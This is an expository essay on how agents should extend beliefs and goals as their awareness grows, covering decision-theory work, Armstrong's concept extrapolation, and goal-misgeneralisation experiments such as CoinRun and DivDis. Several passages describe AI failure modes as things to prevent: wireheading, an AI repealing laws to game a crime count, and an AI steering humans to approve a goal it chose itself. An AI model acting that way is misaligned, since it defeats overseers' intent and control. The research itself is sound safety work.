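Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, doubts that any formal rule could work. Suppose you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In a second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you think the tails side always shows a lion. Then you realise that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets a probability of 0.2 in each case, these are natural ways to make room for it:

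| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

In the flat, the landlord and Bob stay equally likely, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6. With the coin, heads and tails stay equally likely, and only the lion loses probability. The two cases had the same structure and numbers beforehand. Preserving the odds between every pair of old possibilities would give both the other tenant and Stonehenge a probability of zero.

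You would be astonished to discover another tenant in a small flat you had visited many times, but only mildly surprised to find one in what looked like shared accommodation. Mahtani concludes that something besides your conscious beliefs must explain the difference, and suggests that you already had attitudes, in the form of dispositions, to the possibilities you hadn't thought of.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that awareness growth has two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new set. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that we need a theory of the first stage before we can judge a rule for the second. This might save reverse Bayesianism as a rule about beliefs, but the rule would then depend heavily on a theory of how the old possibilities correspond to the new ones, which is the problem of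 translation again.

Mahtani's suggestion is more promising for human values than for the robot's, because a robot with only a list of numbers has no dispositions to discover. Someone who has never thought about taking coins from a neighbour's floor may still be disposed to feel that it would be wrong. If they discover this disposition, a conservative extension could take account of it as well as the preferences they had already formed, since it too is a fact about their values.

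### When old beliefs lose their authority

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew asks why old beliefs should constrain new ones at all. Suppose you know nothing about Jan's politics and think she is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. Then you learn there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4, as you would have if you had known about them from the start. The probability that Jan is a liberal then rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and she is now twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative.

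This reasoning depends heavily on how people happen to classify political views. If a textbook listed ten kinds of liberal, the same method would make Jan a liberal with probability 10/12. But Pettigrew only needs to show that the change is permissible, and it seems permissible for someone who had no better reason for the original probabilities of one third.

Pettigrew also examined what six arguments for the ordinary Bayesian rule of learning imply about awareness growth. Some support no constraint, some support a modest one, and others support one that Pettigrew finds implausibly strict. All six also assume that the agent still accepts its old probabilities as a guide, but a discovery can give it a reason not to. Suppose you assign probability 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. For each possibility, you would pay £1 for a bet that returns £3 if it is true. If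 you buy all three bets, you break even whichever of these she is. Once you realise that she could be a leftist, you can see that the bets together could lose you £3 and could never gain you anything.

The example shows that you must lower at least one of the old probabilities. This is consistent with reverse Bayesianism, which would lower all three by the same proportion. Pettigrew argues more broadly that people sometimes set aside their old beliefs after a discovery, and that no rule of rationality determines when they should. If an agent could likewise set aside its old preferences after every discovery, its designer could not rely on any of them. This is a practical reason to build agents that extend their preferences conservatively, even if rationality doesn't require it.

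### "None of the above"

Some philosophers think the standard theory needs no new rule, because people can always include a catch-all possibility such as "something else". *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) defends this view and treats all awareness growth as refinement. Discovering dramas would then mean distinguishing them within "some other kind of film". Steele and Stefánsson object that an agent can hardly define "something else" without any idea of the full range of possibilities. They add that even if people can think this way, rationality may not require it.

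A catch-all would give an agent an old attitude that covers the new outcome, but it wouldn't settle that outcome's utility. Suppose the robot had given "something else happens" a utility of −2, and the neighbour's coins turn out to be one of many things it covered. As with the guest's coins in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the old value restricts only the average over all of these things. The coins could still have a utility of 10 if another outcome in the catch-all was bad enough.

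In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Karni and Vierø formalize the catch-all by adding a consequence x, meaning "none of the above", to the consequences the agent can describe. With two drugs and two known results, there are nine states, only four of which the agent can fully describe. The agent can consider only gambles that someone could settle, so a gamble can promise an undiscovered consequence only in states where that consequence is discovered.

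Given suitable axioms, we can infer the agent's utility for x from its choices. Karni and Vierø interpret this utility as the agent's attitude to the unknown, which is low if the agent is fearful and high if it is excited. For example, suppose a doctor assigns a utility of 10 to a cure and 0 to a failure. An established drug cures 70 per cent of patients and has no unknown effects, so its expected utility is 7. A new drug cures 65 per cent, fails in 15 per cent and does something unforeseen (x) in the remaining 20 per cent, so its expected utility is 6.5 + 0.2u(x). The doctor should prefer the new drug if u(x) is above 2.5, and if she chooses it, we can infer that u(x) is at least 2.5.

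In Karni and Vierø's model, a discovery can make the agent either less or more worried about what it still doesn't know. Each new region that explorers mapped left less of the Earth unknown, but the discovery of DNA's structure made biologists aware of many more things they didn't understand.

However, the model describes an attitude to the unknown without justifying it. A doctor who dreads unforeseen effects and one who hopes for them can both satisfy every axiom. The utility of x also doesn't determine the value of what is eventually discovered, since even a fearful doctor might be delighted to learn that the unforeseen effect was better sleep. The model covers only new consequences, and Karni and Vierø left the anticipation of new actions to future work.

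### Asking a better-informed self

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some decisions can't be made rationally. Her best-known example is having a child. She thinks people can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they become one, even if other parents describe it. If their decision depends on what it will be like, they have to choose without knowing the value of one of their options. Paul calls such an experience transformative, and it can also change a person's basic preferences.

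Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that the lack of knowledge is unusual, because a future parent may not even know which experiences are possible. They treat it as awareness growth that the person expects but can't describe. For example, new parents may discover a kind of tiredness in which they can still function fairly well. They argue that a rational choice is still possible, because people can ask how a more aware version of themselves would value the outcome.

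They call the principle Awareness Reflection. If you suppose that you will come to value an outcome at some level, and that you will have changed only by becoming more aware, then on that supposition you should value it at that level now. Let v₁⁺, v₂⁺ and so on be the value functions you might have later. Under certain conditions, the present value of an outcome o is

v(o) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) · vᵢ⁺(o), summing over the possible later value functions.

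Suppose you think there is a 60 per cent chance that your more aware self would value being a parent at 8, a 30 per cent chance of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of −5. Being a parent is then worth 4.8 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 5.2 to you now. If you value staying childless at 4, having a child is the better choice. The formula assumes that you are sure your awareness will grow, that nothing else about you will change, that you don't expect the probabilities of events to change, and that you don't mind which of the value functions you end up with.

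Steele and Stefánsson suggest estimating such probabilities by observing similar people who have already made the choice, and by looking at how earlier surprises turned out. Their book describes how Australians released a moth in the 1920s to eat an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. The moth destroyed the cactus, but some other introduced species became serious problems. Someone planning another release can't list everything that might go wrong, but this record is a reason to expect unwelcome surprises. Steele and Stefánsson think such evidence is a better guide than general fear of the unknown or excitement about it, and they regard Karni and Vierø's approach as a last resort.

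This is a good answer for many human decisions, including some that Paul discusses. Its weakness is that it applies only if nothing else about the person changes. Parents often come to care about different things, and it isn't obvious which of these changes count as seeing more clearly. Steele and Stefánsson allow people to defer only to future selves they consider more enlightened, but people have to use their present values to decide which selves those are.

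For the robot, the principle mostly postpones the problem. If it expects to find new rooms, it can try to predict how it will value what is in them. That works if its designers have given it a way to form such values, for example by asking its owner. Otherwise, it will still have the same incomplete utility function when it finds the neighbour's coins, so there will be no later judgement to predict.

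### When unawareness swamps a decision

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion about people who want to do the most good for everyone, including those in the distant future. He argues that they should compare strategies by an expected value that accounts for possibilities they haven't thought of, but that they can't do this precisely enough to judge one strategy better than another. Part of his argument is that new considerations have often reversed earlier verdicts about what does the most good, so the ones still missing might well reverse the current verdict too. The worry is much weaker for local goals, and it doesn't require anyone to suspend judgement about everyday choices such as whether to eat a sandwich.

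One reply, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, recommends preferring simple, robust arguments and otherwise setting the problem aside for practical reasons. This may help people choose among strategies they already understand, but a simple argument can also be wrong about a new option, as "count the smiling patients" was about the drug.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* disputes the diagnosis instead. People sometimes change their estimates after hearing a purely theoretical argument, for instance about wild animals, even though they already knew all the relevant facts. They hadn't done the calculation that combined those facts. This explanation fits the cinema example well, since you knew about the owner and about thrillers before you put the two together. It also gives a reason to think for longer before acting on a new world model. But the doctor can't calculate the value of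 a cure that leaves the patient deaf from her old utilities of 10 and 0, however long she thinks about them. She would have to consider what hearing is worth to her patients, or ask them.

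## Concept extrapolation: extending a goal when its features come apart

In the doctor's old model, "cure" stood for several things that had always happened together: the illness ended, the patient went home, and the patient could still hear. Stuart Armstrong thinks most concepts in people's goals are bundles of features like this. He and Rebecca Gorman, a colleague at the company Aligned AI, propose that an agent should notice when the features stop occurring together, work out the reasonable ways to extend its goal, and then choose among them. They call this concept extrapolation.

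*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and always came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and replace it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest them for killing patients who soon recovered. People now generally define death by the brain, and they would have to change the definition again if doctors learned to rebuild brains.

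The proposal uses four terms:

- Model splintering is the breakdown of a model's features or concepts on moving to another model.
- Value splintering is the breakdown of a goal as a result.
- Concept extrapolation extends a concept to the new model.
- Value extrapolation is concept extrapolation applied to a value, preference or goal.

Model splintering doesn't always cause value splintering. For example, an AI that only directs traffic could ignore a change in the meaning of "death". Armstrong's *"Generalised" models* gives a human example of both kinds of splintering: a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s, who could be loyal to Croatia, Yugoslavia and communism at once. After Yugoslavia broke up in the early 1990s, this person had to choose, and their old loyalties may not have determined the choice.

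Some concepts have one clear successor when the world model changes. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong said that energy before and after relativity is not quite the same thing but is clearly continuous. But temperature has at least two successors: the quantity physicists measure and the feeling of being hot or cold.

Franklin and colleagues' claim that only mathematical concepts never splinter is true of a formula on its own, but not of a formula used to describe the world. Total rest mass, one of Armstrong's own examples, splinters when an agent moves from Newton's physics to relativity. If an electron at rest meets its antimatter counterpart, the two can turn into a pair of photons. The sum of the particles' rest masses falls to zero, while the rest mass of the whole system stays the same. Newton's physics doesn't distinguish these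 quantities, so an agent that valued total rest mass would have to choose between them.

### Features, environments and probabilities

In 2020, Armstrong set out a formalism meant to cover almost any model, from a physical theory to an AI's picture of a factory. A model has three parts:

M = (F, E, Q).

F is a set of features, such as the temperature of a gas or the colour of an object. E is the set of environments, or combinations of feature values, that the model is supposed to cover. Q gives the probability of some facts about an environment given others. For the ideal gas law, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas, E contains ordinary conditions, and Q predicts any one of the four features from the other three. Including E lets a model represent a theory that works only within limits, such as Newton's physics.

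A refinement is a new model, M* = (F*, E*, Q*), that covers every old environment and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. *Technical model refinement formalism* links the two models with a map q from new environments to old ones. For example, the van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by accounting for differences between gases. For a mole of gas in a one-litre container at 300 kelvin, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar for any gas, while the van der Waals equation gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 bar for carbon dioxide. The old model has one environment for a container with a given temperature, volume, pressure and amount of gas. The new model has several, and q maps them all to that one by dropping the extra features.

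To compare the models' predictions, we can put an old question to the new model. If A and B are sets of old environments, the new model's probability for A given B is

Q*(q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B)),

where q⁻¹(A) is the set of new environments that q sends into A. These probabilities have to be at least as good as the old ones.

De Blanc's map φ also ran from the new model to the old, but it covered every new state. The map q covers only a part of E*, which Armstrong calls E*₀, and leaves out new environments with no old counterpart, such as those in which the robot is in the neighbour's flat. Now let R be a reward function on the old model, which plays the part of the utility function here. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new model such that

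R*(e) = R(q(e)) for every e in E*₀.

This is the earlier definition of an extension in different notation, so R* can take any value on environments that the old model didn't cover.

Refinement is a broad term. An agent refines its model if it predicts better with the same features, applies the same features to more environments, or adds features. One commenter objected that this combines two different problems, a change in the agent's model and a change in its surroundings. Suppose someone trains a program on pictures of black cats and white dogs, and it learns to sort them by colour. It then fails on a picture of a white cat, although its model hasn't changed. Armstrong asked why the difference matters if the same remedies help in both cases. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention, since one problem calls for changes to the program's surroundings and the other for changes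 to the program. This is a fair point for engineers, but for an agent with new actions the two problems usually occur together, because a better model leads the agent into new surroundings, as the building plan could lead the robot into the flat.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main example borrows two kinds of object from Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow. Suppose an AI's old model describes only colour and texture, and its reward is the number of red objects. Its new model adds shape and whether an object glows. Let R_red count the red objects, R_smooth the smooth ones, R_cube the cubes and R_dark the objects that don't glow. Then

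αR_red + βR_smooth + γR_cube + δR_dark

is a refactoring of the old reward whenever α + β + γ + δ = 1, because every rube has all four features and every blegg has none.

The weights can be negative. For example, Armstrong considers the mixture R_cube + 0.5R_smooth + 0.5R_dark − R_red, which penalises an object for being red. The table compares it with simpler refactorings. The furry objects in the last two rows do not glow.

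| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Count cubes | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furry red cube | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Furry red egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The mixture causes no problems as long as there are only rubes and bleggs. If the AI can see only that an object is red, it can infer from Q that the object is also a smooth cube that doesn't glow, so it still gives the object a value of 1. Even if some rubes turn out to be reddish purple and some bleggs bluish purple, every refactoring still separates rubes from bleggs in the same way. So Armstrong's first definition was that a new model splinters a reward if some refactorings give different values to an environment that has a probability above zero.

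This definition turned out to be far too strict. Suppose the factory makes one more ordinary rube. "Count every red object except that one" is also a refactoring, since it matches the old reward on every old environment, but it now gives a different count from "count every red object". By this definition, any new object would splinter any reward, and so would letting the factory run for a few more seconds. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" is similar. He invented the word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

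Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which satisfy three conditions:

- They approximately match the old reward on the environments that the old model covered.
- They have a simple definition in terms of the new features and the old reward.
- The new features themselves have simple definitions.

A new model splinters a reward if the reward has no natural refactoring, or if it has several that disagree substantially. "Count the red objects" and "count the cubes" are both natural, while "count every red object except that one" is not. A single furry red egg among a billion rubes would splinter the reward only slightly, so Armstrong suggests treating splintering as a matter of degree.

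### Looking back to the original examples

A chain of natural refactorings can lead to a reward that isn't the only natural refactoring of the original. Suppose every red object in a factory is a cube and every blue one is an egg, but colour and shape vary independently outside it. An AI that can see only colour leaves the factory and keeps counting red objects, the only natural way to extend its reward. Later it gets a camera that shows shapes. Its current reward is clearly about red objects, so there is again only one natural extension. Neither step splinters the reward. But if the AI compares its latest model directly with the factory, it finds that "count the cubes" fits the original examples as well as "count the red objects" does.

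The same thing could happen to the coin-collecting robot. In its owner's house, all the coins are the owner's, and the robot's model has no feature for ownership. When it gets the plan of the whole building, "count the coins" extends naturally to the neighbour's flat. When it later learns about ownership, "count the coins" still seems clear, so it carries on taking the neighbour's money. If it looked back to the house, it would find that "count the owner's coins" also fitted there.

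Armstrong concludes that an AI should compare each new model with the one in which it learned its reward, rather than with the latest refactoring. This is one of the most useful results of the formalism, because an agent that updates its goal step by step can settle an important question without noticing it. But the agent has to keep records detailed enough to recover features it didn't originally look for. If it stored only the colours of the original objects, it couldn't later find out that the red ones were cubes.

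*Reward splintering for AI design* shows how such a check might work. After each conversation with an AI, users click to say whether they were happy or disappointed, and the AI gets a reward of 1 for each happy click. The AI then adds a feature for whether the user smiled, goes back over its old data and finds that smiles match the reward almost perfectly. The feature behind the reward has now splintered, since either clicks or smiles could explain the reward. The reward itself hasn't, because anything that increases happy clicks also increases smiles, and vice versa. It splinters only when the AI meets users who smile and leave without answering, or bored users who click at random.

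### Features that the examples never varied

Examples provide no information about features that were the same in all of them. Suppose people train an AI to tell happy humans from sad ones and then ask it to produce more happiness. It might replace everyone with smiling humanoid robots, because none of the examples, happy or sad, was a robot. Armstrong's remedy is a reward that also favours environments like those in the training data. He defines a background reward as

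R_M(e) = log Q(e),

which is 0 if an environment is certain and falls as it becomes less probable.

Let R be the reward from the training examples. Armstrong suggests either multiplying R_M by (max R − R), where max R is the highest reward in training, or using R + αR_M for some positive constant α. The flaw in multiplying is that every environment with a reward of max R scores 0, unless it is strictly impossible. Nothing in the training range can score higher, so a world of smiling robots would score as high as a world of happy people.

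The sum works better. Suppose happy people have a reward of 8 and a probability of 0.01, robots have a reward of 10 and a probability of one in a billion, and α is 1. Using natural logarithms, the people score 8 − 4.6 = 3.4 and the robots score 10 − 20.7 = −10.7.

Armstrong thinks such a reward is almost certainly too restrictive to use. If the date is one of the features, everything after the end of training is improbable, so the AI is penalised just because time has passed. The reward would also penalise people who lack a feature that everyone in the training data shared. And it would discourage nearly every new action. The robot's old model gives being in the neighbour's flat a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the robot would never go there, even to put out a fire. Armstrong suggests capping the penalty, but the robot would still avoid the flat just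 because it is unfamiliar.

He proposes two ways to loosen the restriction. People can provide more varied examples, such as robots labelled as failures, so that the ordinary reward covers the difference. They can also tell the AI which features may vary, for example by letting the date change freely, or by telling a medical AI that digestion and brain activity may not always occur together and that brain activity matters more.

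Both remedies require people to know in advance which features matter. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that learns to drive people to the airport by studying good trips. The passengers always arrived alive and the taxi was always yellow, so the AI has no reason to treat survival as more important than color. A person can easily tell it which requirement to relax, because people have already thought about both features. Giving this guidance is much harder for the results of an action that nobody has imagined.

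### Why Armstrong studies imperfect models

Researchers often approach such problems by defining an ideal and then approximating it. For example, AIXI is defined over every computable environment, and some reward-learning methods start with a list of reward functions assumed to contain the true one. Armstrong argues that this approach neglects the source of these problems, which is the transition from one imperfect model to the next.

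One of his reasons is that an ideal agent may not notice anything unusual. When AIXI moves from classical to quantum physics, it lowers the probability of some programs and raises that of others, as it does after every observation. Nothing in its calculations indicates that this is a good time to reconsider its goal. The change can always be described afterwards as ordinary Bayesian learning, but only if the description includes from the start the feature that the agent was missing.

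He also argues that nobody has a complete moral theory to approximate. People who believe in objective moral truths hope to discover one, and others hope to construct one, but neither group can give an AI such a theory today. People do have rules of thumb and some experience of extending them. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong described votes for women as a fairly direct extension of "all men are created equal", though the men who wrote those words had not intended it.

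A method for transitions also has fewer cases to settle. A sorting robot needs to know how to handle the odd objects that reach it, not the essence of bleggs. People may never need a theory of how to treat a race of willing slaves if they never create one. An ideal framework can also turn out to be too narrow. If it assumes that every process is computable, it can't represent the hypercomputer mentioned earlier, but a method for moving between models could still apply if someone discovered that such a computer was possible.

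The argument about noticing seems strong, because an agent that doesn't recognise a transition can't respond to it specially. The argument against ideals is weaker, because without an ideal it is harder to explain why one extension is an improvement and another is a mistake, and the result may depend on the order of discoveries. Armstrong partly accepts this. He said in the interview that if people discarded the idea of legal equality and rebuilt it from their raw feelings about fairness, they might end up with something quite different. Looking back to the original examples reduces this dependence on history, but can't remove it when the examples fit several answers.

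### What counts as simple and natural

Armstrong admits that the definition of a natural refactoring relies on vague terms, including "simply", which it uses twice. *Reward splintering for AI design* makes it somewhat more precise. If d(r, R) is the distance between a candidate reward r and the original on the labelled examples, and c(r) is the complexity of r, then the fit of r is

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)).

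Each extra unit of complexity therefore divides the fit by about 2.7, just as an extra unit of error does. Let m(r) be the highest expected reward the AI could get by pursuing r alone. The AI can then measure how far its reward has splintered by

Σ f(r) · m(r) − m(Σ f(r) · r), summing over the candidates r.

This is the difference between what each candidate could get on its own and what a single plan can get for the weighted mixture.

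We can apply this to the choice between smiles and health. Suppose both candidates fit equally well and each has a weight of 0.5. Before the new drug, treating patients was the best plan under either candidate and was worth 7, so the measure was 7 − 7 = 0. With the drug, an agent that counted only health could get 7 and one that counted only smiles could get 9.5, for an average of 8.25. The best single plan for the mixture is still to treat patients, which is worth 7, because the drug is worth only 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9.5 = 5.75. The measure is now 8.25 − 7 = 1.25. It rises as soon as the model contains the new action, before any patient has taken the drug, so it is a better warning than waiting for strange observations.

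But as Armstrong recognises, the formula still has the earlier problem that simplicity depends on a model's vocabulary. People also sometimes want exceptions that look unnatural. One reader imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A good sorting robot should leave them alone, even though Armstrong wanted to exclude rules like "count every rube except that one". The exception becomes simple, and so counts as natural, if the robot's model already has a feature for being on display.

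Armstrong later restated his formalism in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects and the transformations between them. Here the objects are models and the transformations are changes from one model to another. In *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), a category theorist argued that Armstrong had not settled which changes should count as transformations. Armstrong's strictest definition works for compatible models. He also tried looser definitions for incompatible ones, but the critic thought none captured the changes that matter, including ordinary learning from evidence. Without a suitable definition, mathematicians can prove little about when an extension is safe or when no method could find a safe one.

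Armstrong's own assessment was similar. He wrote in *Generalised models as a category* that he was not "fully sold" on category theory as a tool, and his slides list poor integration of features and of better predictions among the approach's weaknesses. In the interview, he said the formalism had reassured him that even very strange changes of ontology fit into one framework, but he didn't know whether it was useful for anything besides thinking. The formalism describes the problem clearly but doesn't provide a procedure for solving it.

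### Sudden reversals

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pressed Armstrong on cases like grue. Suppose Filan has always wanted a high bank balance. The blockchain, the record of Bitcoin transactions, keeps growing. His past behaviour fits "always keep the balance high", but it also fits "keep the balance high until the blockchain reaches a certain length it has never had before, and then keep it low". Once the blockchain reaches that length, an AI can't compromise between these goals, because one is to keep the balance high and the other is to keep it low.

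Armstrong agreed that models splinter constantly and that the number of possible extensions is huge. He replied that there should be some sign beforehand of a real reversal, such as Filan saying that he planned to cash out. Without one, he would treat strange extensions as cancelling each other out, much as we ignore the chance that waving an arm will cause a tsunami in three years because it might equally well prevent one. Filan objected that if a pound is worth 1 under one extension and −1 under the other, the average is 0, so the AI would stop valuing the money.

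The answer depends on which extensions the AI averages. Armstrong paired an extension in which people suddenly stop valuing something with one in which they value it twice as much. A pound is worth 0 in the first and 2 in the second, so the average is its old value of 1. An extension that reverses the pound's value to -1 would have to be paired with one in which it is worth 3. So averaging preserves the old value only if the AI centres its weights on that value, which assumes that values normally continue as before. This is reasonable, and Armstrong compared it to assuming that nature will go on as it has. But it doesn't help with the coins next door, because they have no old value for the AI to centre its weights on.

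Armstrong didn't want to rely on simplicity either, and put more weight on meta-preferences, preferences about what one's preferences should be. If asked whether they would like to value the opposite of everything once the blockchain was long enough, people would say no. Given his earlier result with Mindermann, an AI can treat such answers as evidence only if it starts with assumptions about how people's statements relate to what they want.

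Programmers may also build such judgements into the method. Armstrong, for instance, hopes to find a purely formal definition of wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to measure. The signal is usually a much smaller part of the world than the thing it measures, so a formula might detect the difference. He put the chance that a good enough formula exists at 40 per cent, and said he would add it to the definition of value extrapolation if he found one.

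These replies work well for the blockchain, because nearly everyone agrees that its length is irrelevant. They also show that "natural" can't be a purely mathematical idea and has to include some of what people already think about their values. People have fewer such thoughts about unfamiliar outcomes than about bank balances.

### Features that an agent's own power changes

*Reward splintering for AI design* also describes an AI that acts as both a police officer and a social worker. Some of its examples reward it for making people happy and others for enforcing the law, but none involves both. When the two goals conflict, as they might at a noisy party, the examples don't show how to combine them. The AI may find a feature that explains both rewards, such as the approval of its programmers, and use that to settle the conflict. Learning more can therefore bring features back together as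 well as split them.

Then the AI becomes powerful enough to change the law. During training, the law was either fixed or changed for reasons outside the AI's control, so the examples don't determine whether its job was to enforce the law as it stood, to enforce whatever law exists, or to keep the number of unpunished crimes low. If its job was to keep that number low, it can do very well by repealing half the criminal code. *Reward splintering for AI design* counts this as a form of model splintering that calls for extra caution. This is the part of the proposal closest to the problem of new actions, since the correlation breaks because of what the AI can now do.

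An AI can detect this only if its model separates the law from its enforcement. If the robot with the building plan never acquires a feature for ownership, "count the coins" is the only natural refactoring it can express, the measure of splintering stays at zero, and the robot goes next door without hesitation. The varnished floor was dangerous for the same reason. Looking back to the original examples doesn't help, because the robot would interpret them using the same incomplete set of features.

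Armstrong recognises a version of this difficulty. He regards asking humans to choose between extensions as a stopgap for present systems, and said that people wrongly assume his method depends on it. A sufficiently capable AI could often predict how people would answer each question it might ask. If different questions would lead to different reward functions, the AI would in effect be choosing its own goal by choosing which question to ask, and getting people to approve it.

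Armstrong thinks it is harder to get the right extension onto the list of candidates than to choose it afterwards. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy people. "Make videos of happy people" fits the examples best, but an AI with a good model of the world should also easily find "make people happy", which fits them far better than goals about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he strongly believed this but hadn't proved it. It seems plausible for happiness, which an AI would have many other reasons to represent, but it is less plausible for a feature that starts to matter only when a new action becomes possible.

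New data can help by showing which features can occur separately. In another of Armstrong's examples, a program learns from pictures that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but the program could also tell the pictures apart by any curve or stroke. If it then sees unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it has a reason to treat the upper and lower digits as separate features. If it instead sees pictures that join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, it should separate the halves. Armstrong and Gorman's group worked on such image problems first. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, later called the general problem solvable after success in a simple video game.

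For an action that nobody has taken, the agent has no new pictures and must rely on its model's predictions. These are enough to reveal the problem with the smile-inducing drug, because the model already has features for both smiles and health and predicts that the drug will cause smiles without health. But if a drug cured patients and left them deaf, a model without a feature for hearing would predict only the cures.

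## Experiments on extending a learned goal to new situations

Armstrong and Gorman's group tested concept extrapolation in a video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles and enemies in between. The coin is the only source of reward. Because the coin always lies at the end, "get the coin" and "go to the right" lead to the same moves in every level.

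### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on game levels with a coin always at the end, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal. They thought it could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent can do much more in pursuit of the wrong goal.

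The problem was easy to fix in this game. Agents were much more likely to go for the coin when it was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was also enough to fix the problem. It was harder to fix in a maze, where agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region during training.

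In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether this was an error depends on what the designers wanted, since the training reward was consistent with both "find yellow things" and "find lines".

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any reward in the new levels. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and recorded what it saw in the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the training images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at a typical picture for each candidate and choose the coin. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps on the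 new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The final test used 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did little better than an agent that ignored the coin. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back and got it.

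This is good evidence that the ACE agent's goal had changed, but Armstrong and colleagues' claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. Their agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. They didn't compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in similar levels, which would have shown how many of those misses were due to the difficulty of the game. Unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agent also practised on the new levels, which may explain part of the gain.

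CoinRun agents have the same moves in training and testing, and each move has the same effect in both. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can resolve an ambiguous goal, not how it values the results of a new action.

### Predictors that agree on old data and disagree on new data

ACE is proprietary, but *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes DivDis, a classification method based on the same general idea. Suppose a program learns from pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could sort them by animal or by background and be right every time. DivDis trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads, and each head has to label every training picture correctly. Training also uses unlabelled pictures from the new setting, such as cows on sand, and pushes the heads' answers on these pictures towards statistical independence.

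The method does this by minimising the mutual information between the heads,

I = Σ p(a, b) · log₂[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ],

where a and b are the answers of two heads and the sum covers every pair of answers. Suppose "cow" and "camel" are equally common answers. If one head copies the other, I is 1 bit. If it always gives the opposite answer, I is also 1 bit, because it still relies on the same feature. This is why Lee and colleagues didn't just reward disagreement. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, a head that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background have an I of 0.

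Someone then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds, after removing every training picture that showed a water bird over land or a land bird over water. They scored each method by its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, while a pair of networks trained without the push towards independence scored 34.8. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also beat two other methods that used 128.

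DivDis did less well on photographs of faces in which the misleading feature was only partly correlated with the label. It reached 55 per cent, while a rival method reached 81.1 per cent. But the rival method needed extra labels to tune its settings, and without them it fell to 40.6 per cent.

Aligned AI built the HappyFaces benchmark for this kind of problem. In its labelled pictures, smiling faces have the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces have "SAD". Some of the unlabelled pictures pair a face with the wrong word. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, and better algorithms need fewer mismatched pictures. When 10 per cent of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched, Aligned AI's method scored 92.5 per cent. Mostly random behaviour can score 75 per cent.

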